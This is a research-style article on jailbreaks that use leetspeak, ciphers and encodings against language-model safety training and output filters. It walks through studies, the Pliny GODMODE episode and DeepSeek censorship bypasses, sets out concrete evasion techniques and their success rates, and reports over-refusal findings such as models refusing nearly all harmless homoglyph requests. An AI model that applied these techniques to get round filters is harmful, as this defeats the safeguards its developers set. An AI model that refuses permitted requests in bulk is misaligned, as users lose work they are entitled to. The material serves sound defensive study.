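# Leetspeak and Other Mangled-Text Jailbreaks Against AI Output Filters

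## How altered spelling gets past a text filter

Leetspeak swaps letters for similar-looking digits or symbols, such as 4 for A and 3 for E. It dates from the bulletin board systems of the 1980s, which were online message boards that predated the web. Its name comes from "elite", the status that gave a user access to a board's restricted areas. People now use leetspeak in jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to give an answer its developer meant it to refuse. The user asks the model to write its answer in leetspeak or in a cipher, a reversible rule for turning text into other symbols. A program that checks the answer for forbidden content may then miss it.

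### From bulletin boards to TikTok

According to Dictionary.com's entry *1337*, leetspeak began when users swapped in numbers and symbols as board administrators cracked down on what they shared, and sometimes simply to be different. *Are you l33t?* (C4r00s0, 2004), a Network World article with a joke byline, gives similar explanations. It suggests that users were either dodging keyword searches or making a sort of graffiti in a drab text-only world, and does not choose between the two.

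Evasion clearly drove much of leetspeak's later development. Sherblom-Woodward (2002), in *Hackers, Gamers and Lamers*, a Swarthmore College linguistics paper, traces the major developments to filters and search bots. Some newsgroup administrators filtered out any mention of hacking, so members misspelled the word. When the administrators added the misspelling to their lists, the members changed it again. Sites offering pirated software then used leetspeak to hide from copyright holders' bots, which searched for product names. Visitors to these sites had to guess the spelling to find anything with a search engine, and Sherblom-Woodward suspects that this is why leetspeak first settled into standard forms. C4r00s0 notes that by 2004 spammers were disguising drug names in subject lines in the same way.

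On social media the practice has become "algospeak", which *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media* describes as a growing lexicon of alternative spellings, symbols and euphemisms for getting past automated moderation. Users write "seggs" for "sex" and "le$bean" for "lesbian". Many of them are not breaking any rule. In mid-2022 interviews with nineteen TikTok creators, one who made educational videos about sexual assault said that TikTok took down a video that spelled out "harassment" but left up a partly censored spelling. Odd spelling is therefore poor evidence of bad intent, and a filter that blocked all of it would block posts from many ordinary people.

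### Two safeguards, and how to tell which one failed

A chatbot's developer can stop harmful answers in two ways. Safety training teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. An output filter is a separate program that checks the model's answer and can block it. The filter is often a language model too, in which case it is called an output classifier.

An answer in altered spelling may get past either the model's safety training or the output filter. Safety training works through examples, and if nearly all of them are in ordinary prose, the model may not refuse a request for a coded reply. The filter has to recognise forbidden content in whatever text it receives, and it lets the answer through if the text no longer resembles what it was built to handle. The model can therefore fail while the filter works. A filter can also be very poor at detecting leetspeak without anyone noticing, because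 the model always refuses first.

Reports of jailbreaks often don't distinguish between safety training and output filters, but what the user sees usually gives some indication of which worked. If the model replies that it will not help, safety training worked, and the attempt didn't test the output filter, which never had a harmful answer to check. If an answer starts to appear and then vanishes, the model failed to refuse and a filter caught the result. If the whole answer stays up, safety training failed and so did any output filter, though an outsider often cannot tell whether there was one.

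A flat refusal is less clear evidence than a wiped answer. Some services also run an input classifier, a separate model that checks the user's request, and its stock message can look just like a refusal from the main model. When an answer is wiped, the model must have written something for the filter to remove.

### Why "p4ssw0rd" gets through

The simplest output filter checks each answer against a list of blocked words. If the list contains "password", an answer that spells it "p4ssw0rd" still passes, because the filter compares strings of characters and the two strings are different.

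The operator can add "p4ssw0rd" to the list, as the newsgroup administrators did, but many other spellings would still get through. Sherblom-Woodward's table of basic leetspeak gives three ways to write A (a, 4 and @) and three to write S (s, 5 and $), and O can be a letter or a zero. "Password" has one A, two S's and one O, which makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 54 spellings that a person can easily read, and the original list covers only one of them. The harder forms of leetspeak, which build letters out of slashes and brackets, allow far more spellings.

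A classifier that learns patterns from labelled examples should catch more altered words, but it can still miss some, partly because of how language models take in text. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) explain in *TokSuite* that a model generally does not process raw letters. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters, and replaces each with an identifying number. The tokenizer's vocabulary depends mostly on frequency, so common words tend to get their own token while rarer ones are split into pieces. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) gives the example of "young", which is one token, and the typo "youneg", which becomes two, "you" and "neg". Similarly, "p4ssw0rd" might become "p", "4", "ss", "w", "0" and "rd", though the exact split varies between tokenizers.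 A person can see that the 4 looks like an A, but the classifier receives only a sequence of numbers that does not include the one for "password".

Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, found that replacing characters changed the token sequence 4 to 10 times as much as deleting words at the same rate. They also tested nine embedding models, which turn sentences into lists of numbers so that similar sentences get similar numbers, and measured how well the models' similarity scores matched human judgements as corruption increased. The share of the original agreement that remained followed the curve e^(−kε), where ε is the fraction of words deleted or characters replaced and k is the rate of decline. For deleted words, k was about 1.5 in every model. For replaced characters, it ranged from 5.68 to 8.70. At a corruption rate of 10%, the models therefore keep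 about 86% of their original agreement with human judgements when words are deleted, but only about 42% to 57% when characters are replaced.

Those figures overstate the problem for leetspeak. Tao and colleagues used random characters, but leetspeak follows patterns that a model can learn if it sees them often enough. Altıntaş and colleagues point out that a tokenizer built on web text full of the typo "teh" may well give "teh" its own token. The same could happen to a popular leetspeak word.

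The other half of the explanation is therefore training data. Evidence on this comes from hate speech detection, where the problem is older. For *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) wrote 3,728 short test cases to find weak spots in hate speech classifiers, and 173 of them were hateful sentences with leetspeak spellings. They tested two copies of the language model BERT, each trained on a different set of labelled tweets, and two commercial products, Perspective from Google's Jigsaw and SiftNinja from Two Hat.

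| Classifier | Hateful cases caught, all types | Hateful cases caught, leetspeak |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, first set of tweets | 75.5% | 48.0% |
| BERT, second set of tweets | 65.5% | 43.9% |
| Perspective | 89.5% | 68.2% |
| SiftNinja | 9.0% | 16.2% |

Both BERT models and Perspective did 21 to 28 percentage points worse on leetspeak. SiftNinja scored lowest, at 16.2%, but it missed nearly all hate speech regardless of spelling, so its score is not evidence that leetspeak made a difference. Röttger and colleagues suggest that such weaknesses could come from gaps in the training data or from a deeper limit in the model's design, but their tests cannot distinguish between the two.

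Later models read leetspeak far better. *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023) reports that ChatGPT correctly labelled between 92.5% and 100% of leetspeak hate speech in each of the nine languages with such cases. The test sets differ, so these scores are not directly comparable with those from 2020, but the gap is too wide for that alone to explain. Reading the words was not enough for good moderation, though. When a post quoted hate speech to condemn it, ChatGPT labelled it correctly at most 41% of the time in any language, and 1.4% of the time in one.

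### Text that stands alone and text that needs the prompt

Leetspeak is a mild disguise because everything needed to read it is on the page. The same is true of Base64, a standard way of writing data with 64 common characters. Base64 turns "password" into "cGFzc3dvcmQ=", which looks like noise, but there is no secret key and any programmer can easily reverse it. Filters that miss such text could in principle read it, including the leetspeak answers sought by Pliny the Liberator, a well-known pseudonymous jailbreaker.

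Agreed code words can get past a filter even when every word is spelled correctly. Suppose a user tells the model to write "teapot" wherever it means "password", and the model answers, "Change your teapot every three months and never share it with a colleague." A filter that sees only the answer can't tell what it means, because the key is in the prompt. Riddles can work the same way if the prompt supplies the facts that make the solution clear. A more capable filter might notice that the teapot sentence is odd, but it would still need the request to interpret it. Some developers have therefore turned to exchange classifiers, separate models that check the answer together with the request that produced it.

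Algospeak includes both altered spellings and code words. Readers can recognize "seggs" as "sex" from its sound. "Accountant" is a code word for "sex worker", and nothing in the word hints at that meaning, but thousands of people use it that way, so a moderator can look it up and a classifier can learn it from examples. Neither is possible with a code that one user invents for one conversation.

### Converting text back before checking it

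The easiest defence is to undo the altered spelling before checking the text. The filter makes a copy of the answer, replaces each suspicious character with the letter it usually stands for (4 with A, 0 with O, 3 with E), and runs its normal check on the copy. "P4ssw0rd" becomes "password", which the filter finds on its word list. A conversion table of a few lines covers all 54 list entries. Engineers call this text normalization, and Tao and colleagues describe it, along with spelling correction, as still the dominant approach to noisy text in production systems.

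A conversion table suits leetspeak because leetspeak has conventions. Pirates needed standard spellings so that visitors could find their files, and those standards also make the table easier to write. The table is not quite one-to-one, though. In Sherblom-Woodward's list, the digit 1 can be an I or an L, so a word with three 1s has eight possible readings, and the filter has to try them all or check them against a dictionary.

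The method does nothing against a code that is not in the table. Shifting every letter of "password" one place along the alphabet gives "qbttxpse", which has no odd characters to convert, so the copy is identical to the original and passes. Conversion can even damage Base64 text. "cGFzc3dvcmQ=" contains a 3, and a filter that turns the 3 into an E can no longer recover the word by decoding. The filter would have to spot the Base64 and decode it before converting any characters. Its builder can add a step like that for every known encoding, but users can invent new encodings more easily than builders can add steps.

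Converting digits to letters also causes false alarms, because digits usually aren't standing in for letters. A leetspeak table turns the order number 1057 into "lost", and it will turn other innocent numbers into words on the blocked list. Some filters also remove spaces to catch people who write "p a s s w o r d", which joins letters from neighbouring words. Such filters have censored the phrase "as suspected" because its first three letters spell "ass" once the space is removed. Checking both the original and the converted text catches more, but each extra version checked is another chance to block something harmless.

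Builders can instead leave the text unchanged and improve the model that reads it. Tao and colleagues found that training models on deliberately corrupted text raised their accuracy on such text by up to 19% without hurting performance on clean text. A large language model can also interpret altered text without a fixed table. In a 2024 test on algospeak, researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-4 coded terms, some with an example sentence. It could often work out what a term stood for, and it did better when it had the sentence. This is consistent with the model using context as well as spelling, and it suggests that a filter should get whole passages instead of isolated words. However, many people already shared the terms in that test. In the teapot example, a longer passage from the answer may raise suspicion, but only the prompt can confirm it.

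## The cipher experiments and the impossibility argument of 2023

By early 2023 chatbots could read several codes that nobody had set out to teach them, and researchers began testing whether they would also answer harmful requests in those codes. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gave a reason to expect that they would, which it called mismatched generalization. A model first learns from a vast range of text, including Base64, leetspeak and old ciphers, but its later safety training covers much less of that range. The model can therefore understand a form of text in which it never learned to refuse.

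They tested the idea on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, with 32 harmful requests adapted from the two companies' safety tests. Leetspeak alone did little. GPT-4 gave an on-topic answer to 9% of the requests, against 3% in plain English, a difference of two answers. Claude answered none. Base64 worked much better, at 34% on GPT-4 and 38% on Claude.

Those Base64 figures are for a coded request with a coded answer. When Wei and colleagues left the harmful request in plain English and asked GPT-4 to encode only the answer, the rate fell to 6%, so an output filter would have had little to check.

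Base64 attacks rarely worked on the older GPT-3.5 Turbo because the model couldn't read Base64, and 91% of its replies were neither a refusal nor an answer. Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models would not solve the problem, since safety training would have to cover every new skill. They also reasoned that a filter that can't decode Base64 can't flag a Base64 answer. They argued for "safety-capability parity", meaning that a safeguard should be as sophisticated as the model it guards.

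### Conversations with GPT-4 in cipher

*GPT-4 Is Too Smart to Be Safe* (Yuan, Jiao and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger test on the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It used 199 queries in each of 11 safety domains, such as crime, privacy and mental health, in both English and Chinese. The prompt told the model that it was an expert in a cipher, explained the cipher, and gave three examples of unsafe exchanges in it. A simple program decoded the answers, and GPT-4 graded them as safe or unsafe. In the crimes domain, GPT-4's grades matched those of human annotators 96.3% of the time on average.

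The English ciphers were all well known. A Caesar cipher shifts each letter along the alphabet, here by three places, so "tea" becomes "whd". Atbash reverses the alphabet, so "tea" becomes "gvz". ASCII, the standard numbering of characters in computing, turns it into "116 101 97". The table shows the results for English queries about crime. Human annotators judged the readability of 50 answers per cipher, and counted an answer as readable if it was natural and relevant to the query.

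| Form of text | Readable, GPT-3.5 | Readable, GPT-4 | Unsafe, GPT-3.5 | Unsafe, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Atbash | 0% | 24% | not reported | not reported |
| Morse code | 0% | 86% | not reported | 55.3% |
| Caesar | 0% | 94% | not reported | 73.4% |
| ASCII | 48% | 100% | 37.2% | 68.3% |
| "SelfCipher" | 100% | 96% | 38.2% | 70.9% |

GPT-4 was less safe than GPT-3.5 in these tests largely because it was more capable. GPT-3.5 never produced a readable answer in the Caesar cipher, so it could not give a harmful one. In ASCII, about half its answers were readable and 37.2% of all its answers were unsafe. If nearly all the unsafe answers were readable, roughly three quarters of its readable answers were unsafe, slightly more than for GPT-4. This estimate is rough because the two percentages come from different samples, but it suggests that GPT-3.5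 was no more cautious than GPT-4 and more often failed to write a readable answer.

Yuan and colleagues also used the label "unsafe" broadly, and in some domains it covered rudeness as well as dangerous help. For example, they present a sarcastic yes as an unsafe answer to a query about whether long phone use harms eyesight. The rates of nearly 100% that they found in domains such as insults are therefore weak evidence about whether a cipher could extract dangerous instructions. The crimes domain is more informative, though nobody checked whether the advice would have worked.

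### Why ordinary English worked too

SelfCipher, the last row of the table, doesn't involve a cipher. The prompt told the model to communicate in an unspecified "Cipher Code", but the examples, the query and the answer were all in ordinary language. GPT-4 still gave unsafe answers 70.9% of the time, almost as often as with Caesar, so encoding can't be the whole cause.

Yuan and colleagues then changed the prompt one part at a time. When they replaced "Cipher Code" with "English" and left the rest alone, GPT-4's unsafe rate fell from 70.9% to 1.0%. They also swapped the unsafe examples for harmless ones:

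| GPT-4, English crime queries | Unsafe answers with unsafe examples | Unsafe answers with harmless examples |
|---|---|---|
| Morse code | 55.3% | 39.7% |
| Caesar | 73.4% | 25.6% |
| ASCII | 68.3% | 2.0% |
| SelfCipher | 70.9% | 1.0% |

With ASCII and SelfCipher, GPT-4's unsafe answers depended almost entirely on the unsafe examples. But those examples were not enough by themselves, since the same kind produced unsafe answers only 1.0% of the time in a plain conversation with no mention of a cipher. GPT-4 seems to have needed both bad behaviour to copy and some sign that this was not a normal conversation. The results for Morse code and Caesar look more like what Wei and colleagues described. GPT-4 gave many unsafe answers in those ciphers even when the examples were harmless, so the coding itself probably weakened its refusals.

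Yuan and colleagues suggest that SelfCipher brings out a "secret cipher" inside the model. The evidence doesn't seem to require this explanation, since the answers in the experiment were in ordinary language. GPT-4 may just have been better at playing the role the prompt assigned it, which would also explain why it did worse on safety than GPT-3.5 on SelfCipher, where both models could read everything.

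Models that can use a cipher don't always give unsafe answers in it. Anthropic's Claude 2 gave readable ASCII answers 96% of the time in the same crimes domain, and none of its answers were unsafe. Whatever Anthropic did in training to prevent unsafe answers also worked in ASCII.

These results are all about safety training. Yuan and colleagues decoded the answers before grading them and did not test a separate output filter. A filter might well have missed the Caesar answers, but it could have checked the SelfCipher answers as easily as any other English text.

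### A proof that no output filter can be perfect

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) proved that, under certain conditions, no program can reliably filter answers by their meaning.

The proof starts from the rule that if such a filter forbids an answer x, it must also forbid any coded version g(x) that the user knows how to reverse. This is reasonable, since the user ends up with the same information. The proof also assumes that the model can apply any code the user describes without mistakes. It follows that if the filter can't determine which codes the user knows, it must permit either every answer or none.

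A toy case shows why. Suppose a chatbot at a village fair can give only four answers. It may talk about the weather, but it must not reveal who won the raffle. A user tells it to swap the answers according to a private code:

| Answer on the screen | Ordinary meaning | Meaning under the code |
|---|---|---|
| "It is sunny" | It is sunny (allowed) | Ann won (forbidden) |
| "It is raining" | It is raining (allowed) | Bob won (forbidden) |
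| "Ann won" | Ann won (forbidden) | It is sunny (allowed) |
| "Bob won" | Bob won (forbidden) | It is raining (allowed) |

The filter receives "It is sunny", which could be a weather report or the coded form of "Ann won". The model can apply the code and the user may know how to reverse it, so under the rule the filter must block the answer. The same goes for "It is raining". The filter already had to block the other two answers, so it now blocks all four. The only other consistent policy is to forbid nothing.

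The general proof follows the same steps. It assumes that some strings are permitted and others are forbidden, then pairs off equal-sized groups of each. The pairing is a reversible code that turns forbidden strings into permitted ones. Each permitted string in the group could then be an encoded forbidden string, so the rule forbids it, which contradicts the assumption that it was permitted. Because the user could choose any pairing, the argument applies to every permitted string.

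The theorem covers only filters that see the answer without the user's message. A filter that also read the message would usually find the key there, as in the teapot example. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't rule out input filters. They argue separately that input filters have trouble with requests that contain programs, because no general method can determine what every possible program will do. But they note that this result doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory.

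The rule is also very strict, because the filter must block anything that could be a coded secret, however unlikely that is. Nearly everyone who receives the answer "It is sunny" has asked about the weather, so a real filter can let it through and accept a few mistakes. The code in the toy case also requires someone to know all the possible answers in advance. Glukhov and colleagues point out that a real attacker usually doesn't, and would need a code that works on any text. Most such codes produce obvious gibberish, which a filter could block without understanding it, though it would sometimes block harmless text too.

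The assumption of accuracy was far from true in 2023. GPT-4 succeeded on only 84% of ordinary tasks in the Caesar cipher, one of the most famous ciphers. A random substitution alphabet that Yuan and colleagues invented did not work even with more than ten examples. Glukhov and colleagues recognise that models make mistakes, but add that a model with a code interpreter could use a program to do the work.

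Some models still fall well short of this assumption. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that none of the open models it covers could decode ROT13, a Caesar cipher with a shift of 13, so a jailbreak that relied on it had no effect. The strongest models come closer. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could decode ciphers that its smaller Haiku 4.5 could not.

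### Filters with less computing power than the model

A filter runs on every message, so in practice it has to use little compute. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, showed that this limit can be a weakness even when the filter sees the whole prompt. Their main theorem is about input filters and relies on time-lock puzzles, which hide a message until someone has done a set amount of computation.

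The standard puzzle uses repeated squaring. Its maker multiplies two secret primes, p and q, to get n, then picks a starting number r and a number of steps t. The solution is r^(2^t) mod n, the remainder after dividing by n. For example, if p = 3, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 5, a solver who knows n = 33 but not its factors squares 2 five times, keeping the remainder at each step, and gets 4, 16, 25, 31 and finally 4. The maker knows the primes, so he can compute (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20 and replace the exponent 2^5 = 32 with 12, its remainder after division by 20. The result, 2^12 = 4,096, also leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 33. This shortcut saves little work here but an enormous amount with very large primes and billions of steps. Cryptographers believe that nobody without the primes can avoid doing the squarings one after another.

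Ball and colleagues describe a way to hide such a puzzle, along with a harmful request locked by its solution, in the word choices of an innocent-looking prompt. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle, recover the request and follow it, but a filter that runs much faster than the model cannot distinguish the prompt from a harmless one. This gives the call for safety-capability parity a mathematical form, but the proof relies on an artificial model that Ball and colleagues built to look for hidden puzzles and follow the requests they lock. They acknowledge that its behaviour may be contrived.

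Ball and colleagues also prove an impossibility result for output filters, which holds even if the filter has access to the prompt and more computing power than the model. The result has little to do with leetspeak. In the proof, the harm is hidden in a puzzle that takes too long for any efficient filter to solve, and a hypothetical judge with unlimited computing power decides what counts as harmful. Ball and colleagues have in mind answers whose consequences are hard to foresee, such as a business plan that quietly excludes certain customers. A leetspeak answer is useful only to a jailbreaker who can read it, and if that person can decode it easily, a filter with the same information can too.

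Real filters often fail on much easier text. *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026) gives results for two open safety classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, on harmful prompts in eight standard encodings, including Base64 and ROT13. WildGuard blocked none of the 100 prompts in any encoding. Llama Guard 3 blocked two in ROT13 and none in the other seven encodings. Anyone can reverse these encodings with a few lines of code, so cryptographic limits don't explain the failures.

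### Decoding the request before deciding

The most direct reply to Wei and colleagues was a change in training. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company taught its o-series models, which reason in writing before they answer, to consult its safety policies as they reason. OpenAI started with a model trained only to be helpful, gave it the relevant policy with each request, and collected its reasoning and answers. Another model, which also had the policy, filtered out the poor ones. OpenAI then removed the policy text from the requests and trained the model on the remaining examples, so that it learned to recall the policy without being shown it. A final round of reinforcement learning rewarded answers that followed the policy.

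OpenAI's main example is a ROT13 message asking o1 how to take payments that the police couldn't trace, and telling it not to print the decoded text. In its reasoning, o1 decoded the message letter by letter, noted that the user seemed to be trying to trick it, checked the policy and refused. Wei and colleagues had used ROT13 as an example of a code that GPT-4 couldn't follow reliably but a successor might, which would create another gap for safety training to cover. In this case, o1's ability to decode ROT13 helped close that gap, because once the model had written the request out in English, it was processing the sort of text that its safety training covered. A filter that converts leetspeak to normal spelling before checking it benefits in the same way.

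OpenAI chose this single example, and it doesn't show how often o1 succeeded. OpenAI does report that o1 resisted a standard set of jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, while also refusing fewer harmless requests. But the blogger thezvi points out in *On Deliberative Alignment* that those jailbreaks were essentially designed against models without this training. The user in the example also asked for a reply in plain text, so the case doesn't show whether an output filter would catch a coded reply.

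OpenAI has since shifted its attention from the user's request to the model's answer. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) argue that training a model mainly to refuse bad requests makes it brittle when the user's intent is unclear, and they propose safety training that centres on the model's output. A coded request can obscure intent, so in principle this training should help, as long as the model understands what it is writing.

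### How newer models handle encoded requests

Small open models now rarely give harmful answers to coded requests, but often because they don't understand them. *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026) covers five models and 10,500 responses. When requests were written in leetspeak or encoded, harmful answers fell almost to zero, while failures to understand the request rose sharply. Those models resemble GPT-3.5 in 2023, and their low rate of harmful answers may not last as they become more capable.

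A high refusal rate can mislead too. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested four open models on text with homoglyphs, characters that look like ordinary letters but have different computer codes. They sent harmful and harmless requests on the same topics. In plain text, Llama 3.1 8B refused 92% of the harmful requests and 10% of the harmless ones. With homoglyphs, it refused 99% of both. Qwen2.5 7B was much better at telling them apart, refusing 91% of the harmful requests and 30% of the harmless ones. A test with only harmful requests would have ranked Llama slightly ahead.

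Zhang and colleagues also sent the requests in normal spelling but kept the surrounding instructions, which said that an encoding was in use. These instructions alone raised Llama's refusal rate for harmless requests from 10% to 83%. In 2023, by contrast, mentioning a cipher made GPT-4 more willing to answer even when there was no cipher. Both models responded more to the framing than to the request. On Qwen, the framing made almost no difference, and the altered characters accounted for the extra refusals.

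More safety training helps models handle altered text, but they still handle plain text better. Zhang and colleagues followed one open model, Tülu 3, through three stages of training and measured how much more often it refused harmful requests than harmless ones. That gap grew from 55 to 80 percentage points in plain text and from 20 to 46 with homoglyphs, so the model remained roughly 35 points worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones when the text contained homoglyphs.

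These models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones, which can read many more codes. Some of the leading models recognise a harmful request in cipher. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes models that refused such requests, replying in the same cipher, but also reports that cipher jailbreaks could still get harmful answers from them.

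## Leetspeak prompts meet output filters, 2024 to February 2025

Pliny the Liberator, also known as Pliny the Prompter, made leetspeak answers widely known in May 2024. OpenAI released GPT-4o on the morning of 13 May, and VentureBeat (2024) reports that about four hours later Pliny posted a prompt on X that bypassed the model's restrictions. With the prompt, ChatGPT would write explicit lyrics or attempt a diagnosis from an uploaded X-ray. The prompt asked for the answer in leetspeak, but it also used several techniques unrelated to spelling.

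On 29 May Pliny released "GODMODE GPT", a custom GPT (a shareable version of ChatGPT with standing instructions set by a user). The jailbreak was built in, so visitors didn't need to know how it worked. OpenAI removed it within hours, after it had spread on X and the news site Futurism had reported on it. According to BGR, OpenAI told Futurism it had acted "due to a violation of our policies". Pliny also publishes jailbreaks in a GitHub collection called L1B3RT4S, a leetspeak spelling of the Latin word for freedom.

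How much the leetspeak contributed is unknown. Tom's Hardware's *'Godmode' GPT-4o jailbreak released by hacker* (2024) describes screenshots in which both the request and the reply were in leetspeak, so the spelling could have affected the model, a filter or neither. Futurism asked OpenAI whether leetspeak had bypassed the guardrails but received no answer. Tom's Hardware also suggests that Pliny may simply enjoy leetspeak and have broken the restrictions some other way.

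The 2023 tests by Wei and colleagues give some support to that idea, since leetspeak alone barely changed how often GPT-4 answered harmful requests. But they measured only whether the model answered, and leetspeak may do more against a filter. To find out, someone would have to run Pliny's prompts with and without leetspeak on a system whose filters they could observe.

### The argument over publishing jailbreaks

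Pliny told VentureBeat that jailbreaks make people aware of what AI can really do, and that guardrails and filters are mostly futile. Jailbreaks also unlock harmless uses, such as humour, songs and medical or financial analysis. Pliny argued that red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, lets companies fix flaws before they do serious damage. Pliny considered public red teaming a service to those companies.

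The safety argument depends on companies fixing what they learn about, and Pliny said none of the published jailbreaks had been fully patched. When people reported that one had stopped working, a few retries or small changes of wording usually got it working again. VentureBeat says OpenAI did patch the GPT-4o prompt. Both accounts could be right if the patch blocked the original wording but missed close variants.

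Anyone can copy a published jailbreak prompt. SC Media's *ChatGPT jailbreak prompts proliferate on hacker forums* describes criminals sharing jailbreaks and using them to write phishing emails. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) are more concerned about universal jailbreaks, single strategies that work on most forbidden questions in a subject area. A beginner trying to make a chemical or biological weapon would need help with many steps and couldn't easily tell a correct answer from a wrong one. A universal jailbreak could provide reliable help throughout the process.

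BGR points out that much of what GODMODE GPT offered was probably already online, though it would take longer to find. That argument is reasonable for hotwiring a car, one of the requests Futurism tried, but weaker for a long technical process, where a model can also answer follow-up questions and help when something goes wrong.

Pliny's work reached defenders. Sharma and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, cite L1B3RT4S for the "God-Mode" jailbreak, which they give as an example of the attacks they wanted to stop. They could have learned the same thing from a private report, without everyone else getting the prompt, though that would not have served Pliny's aim of changing public opinion.

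VentureBeat also asked Pliny which systems were hardest to jailbreak. Pliny named systems with limited inputs, such as voice-only models, and ones with strict filters that wipe the whole conversation, "like DeepSeek or Copilot". GPT-4o was among the easiest. Eight months later, many people with no special skill were getting past DeepSeek's filter.

### DeepSeek and Tank Man

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and its app soon topped Apple's download chart. Users quickly noticed that the app would start answering a politically sensitive question and then delete the answer. PetaPixel's *DeepSeek AI Refuses to Answer Questions About Tiananmen Square ‘Tank Man’ Photo* (2025) describes asking it which well-known photograph shows someone carrying shopping in front of a row of tanks. The app named the photograph, gave its date and got as far as the word "Tiananmen".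 A message then replaced the text, saying the question was beyond its current scope. Fortune (2025) saw the same thing when it asked about the square's historical significance.

A Reddit user then asked about the man blocking the tanks and told the app to replace some letters with other characters, such as A with 4 and E with 3. The Daily Dot (2025) reports that the app answered in that format. Another user got it to criticise the Cultural Revolution for its "d3v4st4ting imp4ct" on Chinese society. The model made mistakes, such as "vi323d" for "viewed", but the answer was still easy to read.

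In *How to outsmart DeepSeek*, Michael Simmons recounts asking the app about Winnie the Pooh, whom Chinese censors suppress because of jokes comparing him to President Xi Jinping. The app overwrote its first answer partway through. When he asked in the same sitting for a reply with 4s and 3s in place of some letters, the answer stayed on the screen.

In these cases the output filter failed, and there is little sign that the model's own training was the obstacle. The model had already begun to answer in ordinary spelling, so leetspeak was not needed to get an answer, but it did change whether the app removed that answer.

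Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, confirmed that the filter was separate from the model. In March 2025 they put 80 sensitive questions to five Chinese chatbots, in English and two forms of written Chinese. They asked each question five times and decrypted the traffic between the chatbots and their own computers. About 62% of DeepSeek's blocks came after the answer had started. "Who is the leader of China?", a harmless question whose answer contains Xi's name, often triggered these late blocks. Altered wording or spelling eventually got past every input and output filter they tested.

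DeepSeek also deleted answers late. Ablove and colleagues found that the withdrawn answers were on average nearly as long as complete ones, and all that text had already reached the user's computer.

They also found that output filters were inconsistent. The filters blocked 349 combinations of question, service and language at least once, but only 29 of those all five times they were tried. A single leetspeak answer that stayed on screen could therefore have been luck. But several people got the same result on different topics, so luck is unlikely to explain them all.

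The trick also worked with non-standard substitutions. In *Making DeepSeek Speak About Tiananmen* (2025), Hombert, a finance professor, describes getting an answer by replacing E with 8 and U with 2, along with more common swaps. His example of the style, "C0D8D D88PS88K", means "coded DeepSeek". Adding a conversion table for ordinary leetspeak to the filter would not have solved the problem, because it would read each 8 as a B and turn the second word into "DBBPSBBK". In December, The Decoder's *Deepseek's V3 is the latest example of state-controlled censorship in Chinese LLMs* (2024) had reported that full stops between letters worked on DeepSeek's previous model.

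Some DeepSeek refusals didn't come from the output filter. The Independent asked "Who is Xi Jinping?" and got the "beyond my current scope" message, but Ablove and colleagues note that users can't tell from the screen whether such a message comes from an input filter, an output filter or the model. The R1 model itself also refuses some political topics, as *R1dacted* (2025) documents. When leetspeak turned an immediate refusal into an answer, it may have got past any of the three.

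DeepSeek's filter may since have become better at judging meaning. Gazzetta's *A Chinese AI censors by coordinates, not keywords* describes tests in November 2025 in which the app still deleted answers midway. However, the word "strike" could pass or fail depending on the argument around it, and a point about political unrest got through when rewritten as one about slow-cooked soup. Gazzetta inferred this from the app's behaviour and reports no tests with leetspeak.

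### Training a filter on altered text

In January 2025, Sharma and colleagues presented Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a much more serious attempt to filter coded text. They guard Claude models against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One classifier checks the user's input and another checks the model's answer.

The "constitution" is a list of rules about what the system should allow and block. Anthropic's public summary, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the example that recipes for mustard are allowed but recipes for mustard gas are not. A model without safety training uses the rules to write thousands of harmful and harmless requests and answers. The developers then create more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, sometimes with several changes at once. Harmful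 content keeps its label in every version, so the classifiers learn to recognise it in more than one form. This addresses the gap in training that Wei and colleagues called mismatched generalization.

Sharma and colleagues also trained the input classifier to block requests that try to set up coded communication, or that would make the answer impossible to understand without the request. The output classifier doesn't have the key to a code like the teapot one, so the input classifier has to block the request before the model answers.

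After each token of the answer, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. Suppose a chatbot must not reveal a raffle winner and starts to write "The raffle winner is Ann". The scores after each of the five words might be 0.05, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9. With a threshold of 0.8, the system stops the answer at "Ann". If the model writes "4nn" instead, the classifier has to recognise it as a name to give it the same score.

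Training such a classifier involves a compromise. In use, only the highest score so far matters, because the system can't resume an answer it has stopped. But training on the highest score alone is unstable, since only one token in each answer then provides a signal to learn from. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained on a mixture:

(1 − ω) × current score + ω × highest score so far

The weight ω starts at 0, so every token counts at first. It rises steadily to 1 by three-quarters of the way through training, after which only the highest score counts.

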